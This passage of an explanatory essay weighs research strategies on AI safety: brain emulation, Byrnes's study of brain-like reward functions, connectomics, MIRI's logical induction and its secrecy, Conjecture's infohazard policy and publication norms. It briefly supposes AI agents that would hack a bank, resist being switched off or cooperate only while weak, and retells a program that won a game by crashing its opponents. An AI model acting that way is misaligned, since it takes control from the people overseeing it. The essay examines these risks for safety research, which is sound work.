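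Other defenders of emulation deny that it would teach AI developers much. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, from a foundation that promotes the field, reports a discussion in which Randal Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily help AI research. Someone who copies a brain doesn't need to understand its algorithms, just as someone can photocopy a page without being able to read it. Yet elsewhere Carboncopies recommends emulation research as a hedge because human-level AI may depend on insights from the human brain, which is hard to fully reconcile with the first argument. Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could succeed by pure copying, because every proposal he has seen for making emulation easier relies on models, training or shortcuts.

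Partial progress might have benefits too. *Digital people could make AI safer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the suggestion that the neuroscience behind emulation could lead to better brain-computer interfaces, which might help with AI safety long before anyone emulates a person. Steven Byrnes agrees with most of Benson-Tilsen's case but makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring. If these views are right, some partial progress would do more good than harm.

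Benson-Tilsen lists several ways in which he could be wrong himself:

- Emulating only the brain's fast electrical activity, without learning, might be fairly easy and already useful. He doubts this, because he thinks a person who lasts one minute would be about as useful as a current language model.
- Some kinds of emulation research, such as mapping that doesn't try to uncover how the brain learns, might do more good than harm.
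- AI developers might find partial emulations much harder to exploit than he thinks.
- Another group might discover the brain's dangerous algorithms first, without yet having turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little left to give away, and it might be worth racing to finish.

That last possibility has become less remote. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) covers the funding of a company where, according to Benson-Tilsen, one neuroscientist wants to collect brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". Benson-Tilsen says that another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. These groups reduce the counterfactual effect of any leak, because they may find the same things anyway. They are also ready to buy any better method of reading the brain, including the probes that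 Eth wanted to promote.

Benson-Tilsen's impression is that few ideas have passed from neuroscience into AI so far. He thinks this is because neuroscientists have been able to emulate so little. His argument therefore lacks a clear historical example, and is a prediction about emulation projects that get much further than any has yet.

### What $100 million would buy

The 2026 memo tries to put a number on the benefit of investing before human-level AI arrives. It finds no role for emulations if AI development simply continues, because other AI would be far cheaper and more capable. They could help only if governments recognised the danger, agreed on a worldwide moratorium on further AI development, and kept it in force until emulations were ready. For an investment of $100 million, the calculation has four parts:

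1. The money brings emulation forward by about 0.3 months. The effect is small because human-level AI could later redo most of the work.
2. Those 0.3 months have a 0.3% chance of making the difference between emulations arriving before the moratorium collapses and arriving too late.
3. There is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics permits a moratorium, which together make 1%.
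4. In that case, having emulations in time lowers existential risk by 10 percentage points.

The figure in the second step comes from a simple model. If the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulations take *T* months to build, and the money saves Δ months, then the chance that the saving matters is roughly *h* × Δ × exp(−*hT*). This chance peaks at *h* = 1/*T*. When *T* is 12 months, the peak is about 0.9%, which the memo lowers to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

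Multiplying these numbers gives a reduction in existential risk of three in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected saving of about 24,000 lives, or one for about every $4,000. That would be good value for a health charity, but the memo concludes that the investment is probably not cost-effective. In its model, an investment of $10 million achieves five times as much per dollar, and one of $1 billion about a sixth as much. Most of the inputs are guesses, and changing either of the 10% figures to 50% would make the result five times larger.

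The calculation leaves out the harm from speeding up other AI. The memo estimates that effect separately, in an appendix its author produced with help from the language model Claude, and finds that $100 million would bring AI forward by only about a day. But the benefit is so small that one day's acceleration would cancel it if delaying AI by a year lowered existential risk by just 0.11 percentage points. If a year's delay lowered the risk by a full percentage point, the harm would be about nine times the benefit.

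The moratorium makes matters worse. Benson-Tilsen thinks a long pause would be hard to sustain, partly because people could still discover powerful algorithms with small computers and little money, and he regards emulation research as a covert form of that work. According to the memo, emulations would be of much use only during such a pause, which is therefore also when a leaked partial emulation could do the most damage. Supporters of emulation would have to show that governments able to enforce a worldwide ban could also guard the laboratory they had exempted.

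## Brain-like learning: studying the brain's motives without its learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who makes an exception for wiring maps in the case against emulation, studies AI that would learn and make decisions roughly as a brain does. He doesn't want anyone to build it yet. He expects that somebody will, and he wants to know how to make it safe before they do. A physicist by training, he has worked on AI safety since 2019, according to *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, his own catalogue of his writing. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intelligent work that people can.)

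Unlike the promoters of other paradigms, Byrnes hopes developers will take as long as possible to discover this one. But he can't study brain-like AI without learning things that might help someone build it, so he needs a way to decide which questions to work on and what to publish.

### A learner and the drives that steer it

In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a part has to learn its job. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and consists mainly of the cortex, the folded outer layer. Its outputs are random and useless early in life and improve with experience. Byrnes thinks much the same learning algorithm runs throughout the cortex. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reflexes and drives that genes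 specify. It raises goosebumps when the body is cold and makes food rewarding when the body is hungry.

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, with the Steering Subsystem supplying the rewards. Squirrels and people have broadly similar learning machinery, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward high social status. Similarly, one AI algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for.

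Genes can't refer to anything the cortex will learn. Mice, for instance, run from a dark shape expanding overhead, because it is often a bird. The visual cortex may come to recognise such shapes, but no gene can specify in advance which of its neurons will do so. The reflex therefore relies on a separate, cruder visual system in the brainstem. The same limit applies to abstract ideas such as debt or popularity. Much of Byrnes's research is about how fixed circuits with no access to such ideas can still make a person care about a friend.

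Byrnes finds it suggestive that the telencephalon, which consists mostly of learning parts, fills 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures fit the idea that flexible behaviour needs a large learner, but they don't show that the learner starts out empty. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think the cortex comes with specialised abilities built in. Byrnes describes this debate in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) and says the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins would probably agree with him. If critics such as Pinker are right, motives and intelligence may be harder to study separately than Byrnes hopes.

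Byrnes thinks a machine with a brain-like learner would need a few innate drives to become intelligent. The most likely one is curiosity, perhaps along with a tendency to attend to human speech and activity, since a system without that tendency might spend forever finding patterns in clouds. He thinks it wouldn't need the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and fairness. His main evidence is that some sociopaths can carry out elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly without caring about it. Developers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a bank balance.

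He expects them to take the quickest route, which is to copy the learner, add curiosity and choose an invented drive that suits their business. An AI rewarded for a growing bank balance would earn money in the intended ways while it was weak, but once it was clever enough, it might hack the bank or stop people from switching it off.

### Why he expects something beyond language models

Byrnes's best evidence that a more powerful paradigm is possible is the human brain. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he points out that a brain that evolved long before cars existed can learn to drive one in about a week, whereas teaching an AI to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Readers replied that this comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because a learner driver has already had years of practice at seeing and moving, and people have spent more than a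 century redesigning cars, roads and signs to suit human drivers.

He also points to very long projects. A person can found a company and run it for years until it earns $1 billion a year. In January 2026 Byrnes wrote that language models could do only parts of that job, and that people had to keep assigning them tasks and putting the project back on track. Lists of what AI can't do go out of date quickly, but Byrnes expects this gap to last because he thinks language models get most of their ability by imitating what people have written. He thinks this leaves them poor at working out things far beyond what people already know, though new results could overturn this claim. In his view, imitation also makes them fairly obedient, because they copy how people respond to requests.

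According to Byrnes, a brain chooses what to do by reinforcement learning and planning, pursuing whatever its reward function (the rule that assigns rewards) scores highly. He thinks this is how humanity invented language and science without anyone to copy, and that AI built the same way could go just as far. He also thinks such an AI would tend to be ruthless, because it would have no reason to care about anything its rewards left out.

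How sharply this separates the two paradigms depends on how much language models still rely on imitation. Byrnes maintained in July 2026 that they still relied mainly on it, despite the reinforcement learning developers had added. If he is wrong, or if developers add enough reinforcement learning to change this, the kind of agents he fears could develop gradually from language models instead of arriving as a second frontier. One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* expects the successors of language models to share several features with brain-like systems and thinks this is mostly bad news.

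Byrnes names the prominent AI researchers Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver among the few others who expect the field to return to agents based on reinforcement learning. When forced to give a date, he expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could come sooner or later.

Unlike those three, Byrnes doesn't want to help it along. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), he says it is bad to make such systems more powerful now. He wants the people doing so to work out instead how, and whether, anyone could use them safely. He compares this to space travel, where both enthusiasts and sceptics need to understand how a rocket can kill its crew. If Byrnes is wrong about what will succeed language models, his work will have prepared for a danger that never came, but it will have added little to the danger from language models.

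### A rule for choosing what to work on

The reward function is usually a tiny part of a program, but it has an enormous effect on what the program learns to do. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it would have become superhumanly good at losing if its programmers had swapped the two numbers.

Choosing rewards for the real world is much harder. In practice, a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught, because only detected lies are punished. Byrnes also retells the story of a student's program that learned to win noughts and crosses on an unlimited board by requesting squares so far away that the opposing programs crashed. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. Most neuroscientists interested in AI likewise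 study how the cortex learns from rewards but not how the hypothalamus and brainstem calculate them.

He concludes from this neglect that safety researchers should study the brain's motives rather than its learning algorithm. AI developers have to work out how to make a powerful agent learn and plan in order to build one, so they will do that work whether or not safety researchers help. They don't need to know which rewards would make the agent care about people, so no one may ever find out unless someone sets out to. Publishing that knowledge would also give developers little that they need to build the agent.

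Hawkins studies the brain's learning algorithm rather than its motives. He is trying to reverse-engineer the cortex, and he argues that this is harmless because a cortex has no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. He says somebody will attach a source of rewards, and whether the result is safe will depend on how they design that source.

The rule also exposes a mistake that Byrnes says he has been complaining about for years. A researcher discovers technique X and publishes it because safe AI will need it, without noticing that AI of any kind will need it too. Someone would therefore have published X before powerful AI arrived anyway. Suppose X would otherwise have been published in 2032, and powerful AI would have followed in 2042. If the lack of X is holding developers back, publishing it in 2030 brings powerful AI forward to 2040. Safety researchers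 still have ten years to use X, but they lose two years for all their other work. They gain time to use X only if something else, such as a shortage of chips, determines when powerful AI arrives. Christiano's case for developing RLHF early relied on this kind of gain.

If Byrnes's rule works, it reverses the usual worry about separability, because anyone who borrows from his research will get mostly safety benefits. But "reward functions" is too broad a category for the rule. Agents did poorly at Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, until researchers gave them a form of artificial curiosity. A discovery about how the brain generates curiosity could therefore advance capabilities, even though it concerns rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay that praises Byrnes's synthesis, suggests that evolution gave the brain many specific training goals that help each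 animal learn exactly what it needs. If so, some drives in the Steering Subsystem may matter more for intelligence than Byrnes assumes.

Better rewards might also make agents easier to sell, as RLHF did for language models. Byrnes's account implies that this effect would be small. He expects ruthless agents to behave well at first, because cooperation benefits them while they are weak, so companies could make a lot of money from them without solving the problem.

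Byrnes does not yet have a safe reward function. *Reward Function Design*, the companion to his call for a new field, treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless. It looks for the general principle behind those instincts, but Byrnes claims only some progress. His theory of how the brain produces compassion is mostly hypothesis, and he wants much better maps of the Steering Subsystem to test it.

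### The case for mapping the brain's wiring

Connectomics is the mapping of connections between neurons. In 2023 Byrnes argued that better maps would reveal much about the brain's drives but little about its learning algorithm.

Byrnes reasoned that the cortex holds the results of learning. A wiring map of it is like a list of the connection strengths in a trained neural network, which gives only indirect evidence of how the training worked. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex intensively for decades, and already have a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with more than 500 million synapses. Since the cortex repeats much the same circuit, Byrnes doubts that a whole-brain map would show anything important about that circuit that smaller studies had missed.

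The Steering Subsystem has no such repeating pattern. Byrnes describes it as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with a peculiar function such as tracking loneliness. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten more groups a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, and by then someone would surely have worked out the cortex. A complete map would help researchers decide which groups to study first, but it wouldn't replace these studies.

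Existing brain maps don't serve this purpose. Marblestone and Payne write in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the fragments mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. Even a complete wiring diagram would need a lot of interpretation, and Byrnes would like it to also record which chemical signals each neuron can receive. He would prefer a map of a human brain to one of a mouse brain, because he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

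Byrnes thinks it is hopeless to try to run such a map as a program without understanding it. As an example, he says the fastest modern computer couldn't run Pong, a video game from 1972, in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine. Anyone who wants a working copy of a brain has to find out which details matter, and he thinks the map gives little help with that for the cortex.

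People in the field have wider ambitions. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to speed up the study of brain wiring and enable sophisticated simulations and predictive models of neural circuits. The same microscopes and software can map any part of the brain, so a project that improves them to study the hypothalamus also helps people who study the cortex. Byrnes's argument holds only if he is right that people who study the cortex already know most of what they could learn from a map.

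A human map may also arrive too late. Byrnes now suggests that a bare-bones one could be ready in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short or the technology proves difficult, and researchers would then need years to make sense of it. He forecasts brain-like AI between 2031 and 2051, so the map would help only if that AI arrived towards the end of the range or later. He concludes that the work should start now, because much of it can't be hurried later.

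### How much acceleration is worth accepting?

In 2026 Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen argued under Benson-Tilsen's post on emulation about whether mapping deserves this exception. Benson-Tilsen accepted that mapping alone wouldn't produce an emulation. He had already said in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that he believed "a little bit" in the exception. But he thought publishing a map would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build, and that human cortex might differ enough from mouse cortex to give AI developers new ideas.

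Byrnes admitted that even his ideal mapping project might speed up AI. He thought the safety benefit needed to justify a given amount of acceleration should be "high but not infinite". He agreed that many people had promised a lot of safety for a little acceleration, with bad results. He concluded that researchers should examine each such argument sceptically. He said that rejecting them all would be like ignoring every warning of catastrophe because earlier ones had been wrong.

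Benson-Tilsen put much more weight on the record. Funders had also backed harmful projects because they couldn't tell which promises were sound. He compared them to customers at a used-car lot, who should go elsewhere if they can't tell which car is good, even though there probably is one. A detailed argument might change his mind about a particular project, but even then he wanted the record to keep much of its weight in the decision.

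A funder who took this warning seriously could apply Byrnes's rule by asking whether AI developers would need the result anyway. That should rule out many bad proposals, including those from sincere people who describe a new and more powerful paradigm as controllable or robust. But the funder still has to predict what developers will need, and a proposal to study curiosity could easily pass as harmless research on motives.

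Benson-Tilsen also objected that research on reward functions, though probably safe and worth someone doing, is unlikely to succeed, partly because it is safe. He thinks nobody can understand what values are without understanding how intelligence works, including whether a mind's values would survive as it learned and changed itself, so research that avoids the dangerous questions about intelligence would miss the core of the problem. Byrnes replied that each human generation hands the world to the next without any guarantee of what its children will decide, and that a machine with a good disposition might deserve similar trust. Benson-Tilsen answered that people know roughly what their descendants will value because those descendants will be human, but have no such assurance about a newly designed mind.

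If Benson-Tilsen is right about this, research on rewards has little chance of success. It can still be worth doing because it is cheap and harmless. The same point is a much better argument against a large mapping project, which would cost a lot and might do some harm.

They also disagreed about how soon AGI might arrive. Byrnes puts the chance that it is over 20 years away somewhat below half, lower than Benson-Tilsen does. Using numbers he admitted might be unfair, Benson-Tilsen said he wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause in AI development to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving the safety problem within ten years. If that extra chance lowers the risk of disaster by at most 0.1 percentage points, he is right to refuse whenever each of the two lost years would have lowered it by more than 0.05 points.

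Byrnes doubts there would be such a pause to lose. It would require governments to stop basic AI research everywhere, and he points out that people can still legally study how to enrich uranium cheaply or make plagues. Benson-Tilsen thinks a treaty, professional norms and social stigma could delay the dangerous research considerably, though not forever. They did not resolve the disagreement. Someone who expects a long pause should demand far more from a mapping project than someone who expects the race to continue.

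### A company that wants the learning algorithm

Byrnes guesses that perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort goes into making reinforcement learning agents more powerful as into making them safe. Brain-inspired AI can attract large sums without a safety argument, as the company Flourish shows. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded it in 2025. According to Deutscher, who relays a report in Wired, it raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth came from Jeff Bezos, and the other investors included GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company.

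Flourish's main stated aim is to save energy. The company says that a graphics card in a data centre uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that consumption more than tenfold. To find out how, it plans a laboratory that will use electron microscopes to study cortical columns, which many neuroscientists regard as the repeating units of the cortex. Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to release a model that runs on consumer devices and keeps learning as people use it, along with a memory system that reduces the data needed for training.

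None of the aims Deutscher reports concerns safety, and all are still plans. Flourish has not publicly demonstrated a system that learns like a brain, and a large investment isn't evidence that one will work. More efficient hardware and a model that keeps learning would also be useful for language models, so language model developers are at least as likely to adopt these advances as the advances are to create a second frontier.

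Flourish matters for Byrnes's rule because of the order in which discoveries might come. Its scientists aim to understand, by about 2031, the part of the brain that Byrnes wants left alone for as long as possible. Even if they need twice as long, they will finish before the earliest date he gives for a map of the human brain's wiring.

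## Formal theories of agents, and the choice to keep research secret

Byrnes tries to avoid helping AI developers by working on questions they don't need to answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, studied what reasoning and goals are in general, which is much closer to what someone would need to know to build a powerful AI. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results secret.

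### Understanding agents before building them

MIRI was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. From 2013 it concentrated on *agent foundations*, the attempt to describe ideal reasoning and goal-pursuit mathematically before anyone builds a machine that is very good at them.

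The usual mathematics of rational choice treats an agent as separate from its surroundings, like a chess player looking at a board. But an AI in the real world is part of what it reasons about. It is smaller than its surroundings, it has to predict itself, and its parts may work against each other. Yudkowsky compared building such an AI without a theory of it to aiming for the Moon before anyone had discovered Newton's laws.

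In MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), executive director Nate Soares calls the goal of the theory "deconfusion", by which he means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. MIRI didn't expect the theory to serve as a blueprint, but future AI developers would at least see clearly what problem they had to solve.

### Prices for mathematical claims

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) studied how sure to be of a mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory can't handle this question, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of whatever it follows from. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π may reasonably wonder whether it is a 7. But if it is, that follows from the basic truths of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would already be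 certain of it, and of every other theorem. Real reasoners need time to work things out, and need sensible degrees of belief in the meantime.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture these beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction keeps proving theorems.

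A trader is any strategy for buying and selling that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, which means that the work needed for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Let *V*(*n*, *w*) be the trader's net worth on day *n* if *w* is the correct way of labelling every claim true or false, where *w* can be any labelling that fits the theorems proved by that day. The trader *exploits* the market if *V*, across all such *n* and *w*, has a lower limit but no upper limit, so that the trader can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can exploit its prices.

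Suppose a market kept pricing the claim "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for larger and larger *n*. A trader who couldn't predict a single digit could still profit by buying one share in each claim. A thousand shares would cost $50, and about a hundred would pay out $1 each, for a profit of about $50. By keeping each round of bets small and waiting for the results, the trader could repeat this forever. A logical inductor must therefore settle on a price of about 10 cents, as long as no efficient method predicts the digits better.

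Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors are possible by giving an algorithm for one. Each day, the algorithm includes more strategies from a list of all the efficient trading strategies and gives each a limited budget. It combines their orders, then searches for prices at which those orders can't make more than a tiny profit, however the claims turn out.

Many other good properties follow from the same condition. A logical inductor learns patterns in mathematics long before it can prove them, and its beliefs become fully consistent in the limit. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference. This last property matters for safety because an AI that rewrites itself or designs a successor has to judge reasoning that it hasn't yet done.

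### What a capabilities developer could take

There is no public evidence that any language model developer has used logical induction. Companies don't publish everything they do, but the algorithm's limitations make direct use unlikely. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it wastes computing resources, doesn't make decisions, and has guarantees that apply only in the very long run. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Two years later, Soares wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using it and weren't supposed to.

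An indirect influence would be harder to rule out. Soares suggests that a theory of safe reasoning might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. In interval arithmetic, the computer keeps an upper and a lower bound on each number, so that errors can't grow unnoticed. This makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster, so nobody could use it to speed up AI. Probability theory can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought that a theory like interval arithmetic should go to as many people as possible, whereas publishing one like probability theory might do harm years later. He didn't know which kind MIRI would produce.

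Logical induction shows how much such judgements can vary. Anna Salamon, then a MIRI board member, recalled in 2018 that the organisation had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result wasn't dangerous before releasing it. In 2026 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the paper's second listed author and the critic of brain emulation, said that it "probably shouldn't have been published". He was replying to Byrnes, who had cited the paper as a clear example of work that a ban on even the faintest risk of speeding up AI would rule out. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that he hadn't thought so at the time and that his own part in the paper had not been decisive.

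He didn't name anyone who had used the result, so his remark is evidence that his standards changed, not that the result did any damage. A standard that excludes logical induction would also exclude nearly all theoretical work on AI safety.

### MIRI's years of secrecy

In 2017 MIRI went beyond theory and began looking for new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start. For a few years it tried to develop an alternative paradigm to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of connections that trains modern neural networks. Soares said the new approach didn't need to beat existing methods on speed or ease of use, and that its algorithms wouldn't be classifying pictures of cats any time soon.

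MIRI announced in November 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

Soares gave other reasons for secrecy besides the uncertainty about which kind of theory MIRI would find. He reported that researchers had been shying away from ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside the group. He also thought their half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and explaining them took time away from research. He compared these ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the contents into a few equations.

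Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, though he thought research would still go faster overall. A reader in *On MIRI's new research directions* considered the policy very bad for building a research field but sensible for an organisation that cared only about its own progress. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community".

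In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the search for new foundations had "largely failed", in that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders had never seen the work, so they could not help him find out or learn from its mistakes.

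Secrecy didn't necessarily cause the failure. Most attempts to replace the foundations of a field fail, and MIRI had said from the start that this was blue-sky research. MIRI also continued to receive funding, including about $6.4 million in 2020, more than two thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. It still published selected theoretical work, including a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Whether secrecy prevented any harm depends on how useful the unpublished ideas were, and if they didn't work, publishing them might have done little harm.

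MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. By the beginning of 2024, it had made policy and public communication a higher priority than research, because it thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In December 2024, a member of its communications staff said on the Effective Altruism Forum that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". MIRI gave up on the first step of the bet on an alternative paradigm, getting the alternative to work, and moved to the last, stopping the old line. A law against building dangerous AI doesn't require a working replacement, and campaigning for one wouldn't reveal a research method.

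### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Connor Leahy worked on open-source AI before he came to favor secrecy. In 2019, OpenAI was withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Leahy, then a student, set out to copy the model and planned to release his copy, but people who worried about the precedent persuaded him not to release it. Two other students released their own copy that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. Leahy then co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built and gave away language models, and in 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety.

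Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022. (An infohazard is true information that could do harm if it spread.) MIRI had one default for most of its research, but Conjecture sorts projects into three levels: secret projects, which only named individuals may know about; private projects, which only a chosen group may know about; and public projects, which are open to anyone. These limits protect against careless talk inside the company as well as publication, but colleagues who don't know about a project can't criticise it.

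In February 2023 Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, another co-founder, proposed their own alternative paradigm in *Cognitive Emulation*. They want to build AI that reasons in steps like those a person would take, so that its users can follow the reasoning and know the limits of what it can do. Despite the name, this doesn't involve copying a brain. Developers usually make language models more capable by adding computation that nobody understands, and Leahy and Alfour want to keep such computation to a minimum. They don't claim that the resulting AI would be safe if people used it carelessly or made it superhuman.

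This approach could be absorbed into ordinary language model development, because breaking a large task into steps that people can follow also helps ordinary models with long projects. Safety depends on limiting what the model does inside each step, but a developer could easily remove that limit and let an opaque model carry out the steps.

The 2023 proposal described its aims in much more detail than its methods, so outsiders had little to test. Conjecture followed it in December 2024 with a roadmap for what it calls cognitive software. No published system has yet shown that the approach can match language models across a wide range of tasks.

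### Publishing everything, or only the safe part

Most scientists publish everything they can, and ARIA, a British research agency, chose to release the tools from its Safeguarded AI programme as open source. Publication lets anyone criticise the work, including people with no reason to be lenient. Once the work is public, leaks and careless rivals can no longer expose it.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom concludes that more openness would probably do good in the short term, mainly by spreading useful technology faster. He worries more about the period when advanced AI is close, because openness about science and source code lets followers catch up, and the leading developer may then have no time for a safety measure that causes a delay. For example, a developer with a one-year lead can spend six months on extra testing and stay ahead, but one with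 a three-month lead can't. Bostrom thinks that openness about safety techniques and about an AI's goals is probably good in both the short and the long term.

Computer security offers a precedent for publishing dangerous knowledge. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often announce it, usually after giving the maker time to fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warn against applying that custom to AI. They argue that whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can turn it into a solution and get people to adopt it. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but many harms from AI have no comparable fix.

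Shevlane and Dafoe write about deliberate misuse, but their questions also apply to a new paradigm if the "attacker" is a company that wants only more capability. Such a company can apply a good idea within months. Safety researchers may need years to turn the same idea into a protection, and then have to persuade the company to use it. The only question that clearly leaves room for publishing is whether the company would have found the idea anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point in defence of openly released AI models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that critics should measure how much risk these models add to what people can already do, and that existing studies seldom do so.

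A researcher who accepts Bostrom's distinction might publish only the safety part, which also follows from Byrnes's rule for choosing work. This works well for something like interval arithmetic, but a theory of reasoning that would make an AI both safer and more capable may have no separate safety part. Outsiders would also struggle to check a safety method for a system whose design they couldn't see. And competitors who see a promising safety method for an unusual kind of AI can infer that somebody has made that kind of AI work.

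### Waiting, sharing privately, or not doing the work

Delaying publication leaves open the choice to publish later, and MIRI wanted time to see where an idea led before deciding who should have it. But Soares recognised that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on the idea and the more likely someone would be to find it independently. If other groups together have a 20% chance of finding a result each year, secrecy delays its spread by an average of five years, or two years if the chance is 50%.

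One group's restraint is also weak protection when many groups have the same result. Suppose ten groups have a result that they should keep secret, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one will publish is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). They suggest that each group should give weight to the others' judgement, for instance by publishing only if most of them would. The copies of GPT-2 are an example, since Leahy's restraint made no difference once two other students had decided to publish theirs. GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous, so the failure did little harm.

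Private sharing recovers some of the lost criticism. A developer can show a result to a few trusted experts, and Soares mentions other closed safety groups as possible recipients. But the experts a developer chooses may share its assumptions, and any recipient might leak the result. If each of 20 people has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about a third. People also change jobs and take what they know with them, including which approaches aren't worth trying.

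Sometimes knowing that something works is enough to help competitors reproduce it. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model. DeepSeek was probably working on the problem already, but OpenAI had shown every competitor that it could be solved. Benson-Tilsen likewise expects that in brain emulation, confidence that something is possible will spread even if the data and programs don't.

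The remaining option is not to do the research. This prevents leaks completely, but it also gives up any safety benefit, and someone less careful may do the research anyway. Benson-Tilsen's view of the record still supports this option. He thinks safety research that avoided the ingredients of powerful AI, or studied them in isolation, couldn't solve the problem, because it is too hard for a small group. Public research on those ingredients also failed to solve it, and in his view sped up AI. MIRI's secret project is at least consistent with his first claim. RLHF gives some support to the second, though Christiano would say the acceleration was small and what people learned was worth it.

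Anyone who hopes to replace language models can keep their research secret only temporarily. Secrecy might protect an idea while its inventors find out whether it works and is safe. But to replace language models, they then have to sell it or persuade other developers to adopt it, and either would show the whole industry that it works. At most, secrecy gives them time to make the parts that keep it safe hard to remove.

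## Formal verification: the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or machine does what its designers require. Engineers mostly use it for small, critical pieces of software, such as the core of an operating system. Since 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, has been trying to extend it to AI through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to let powerful AI act only when a proof, or at least a calculated limit on the risk, showed that the action was acceptably safe. ARIA meant to keep the most sensitive part secret, as MIRI had done with its work. It has since cancelled that part and is building open tools that language model developers can use for training.

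### A model, a specification and a checker

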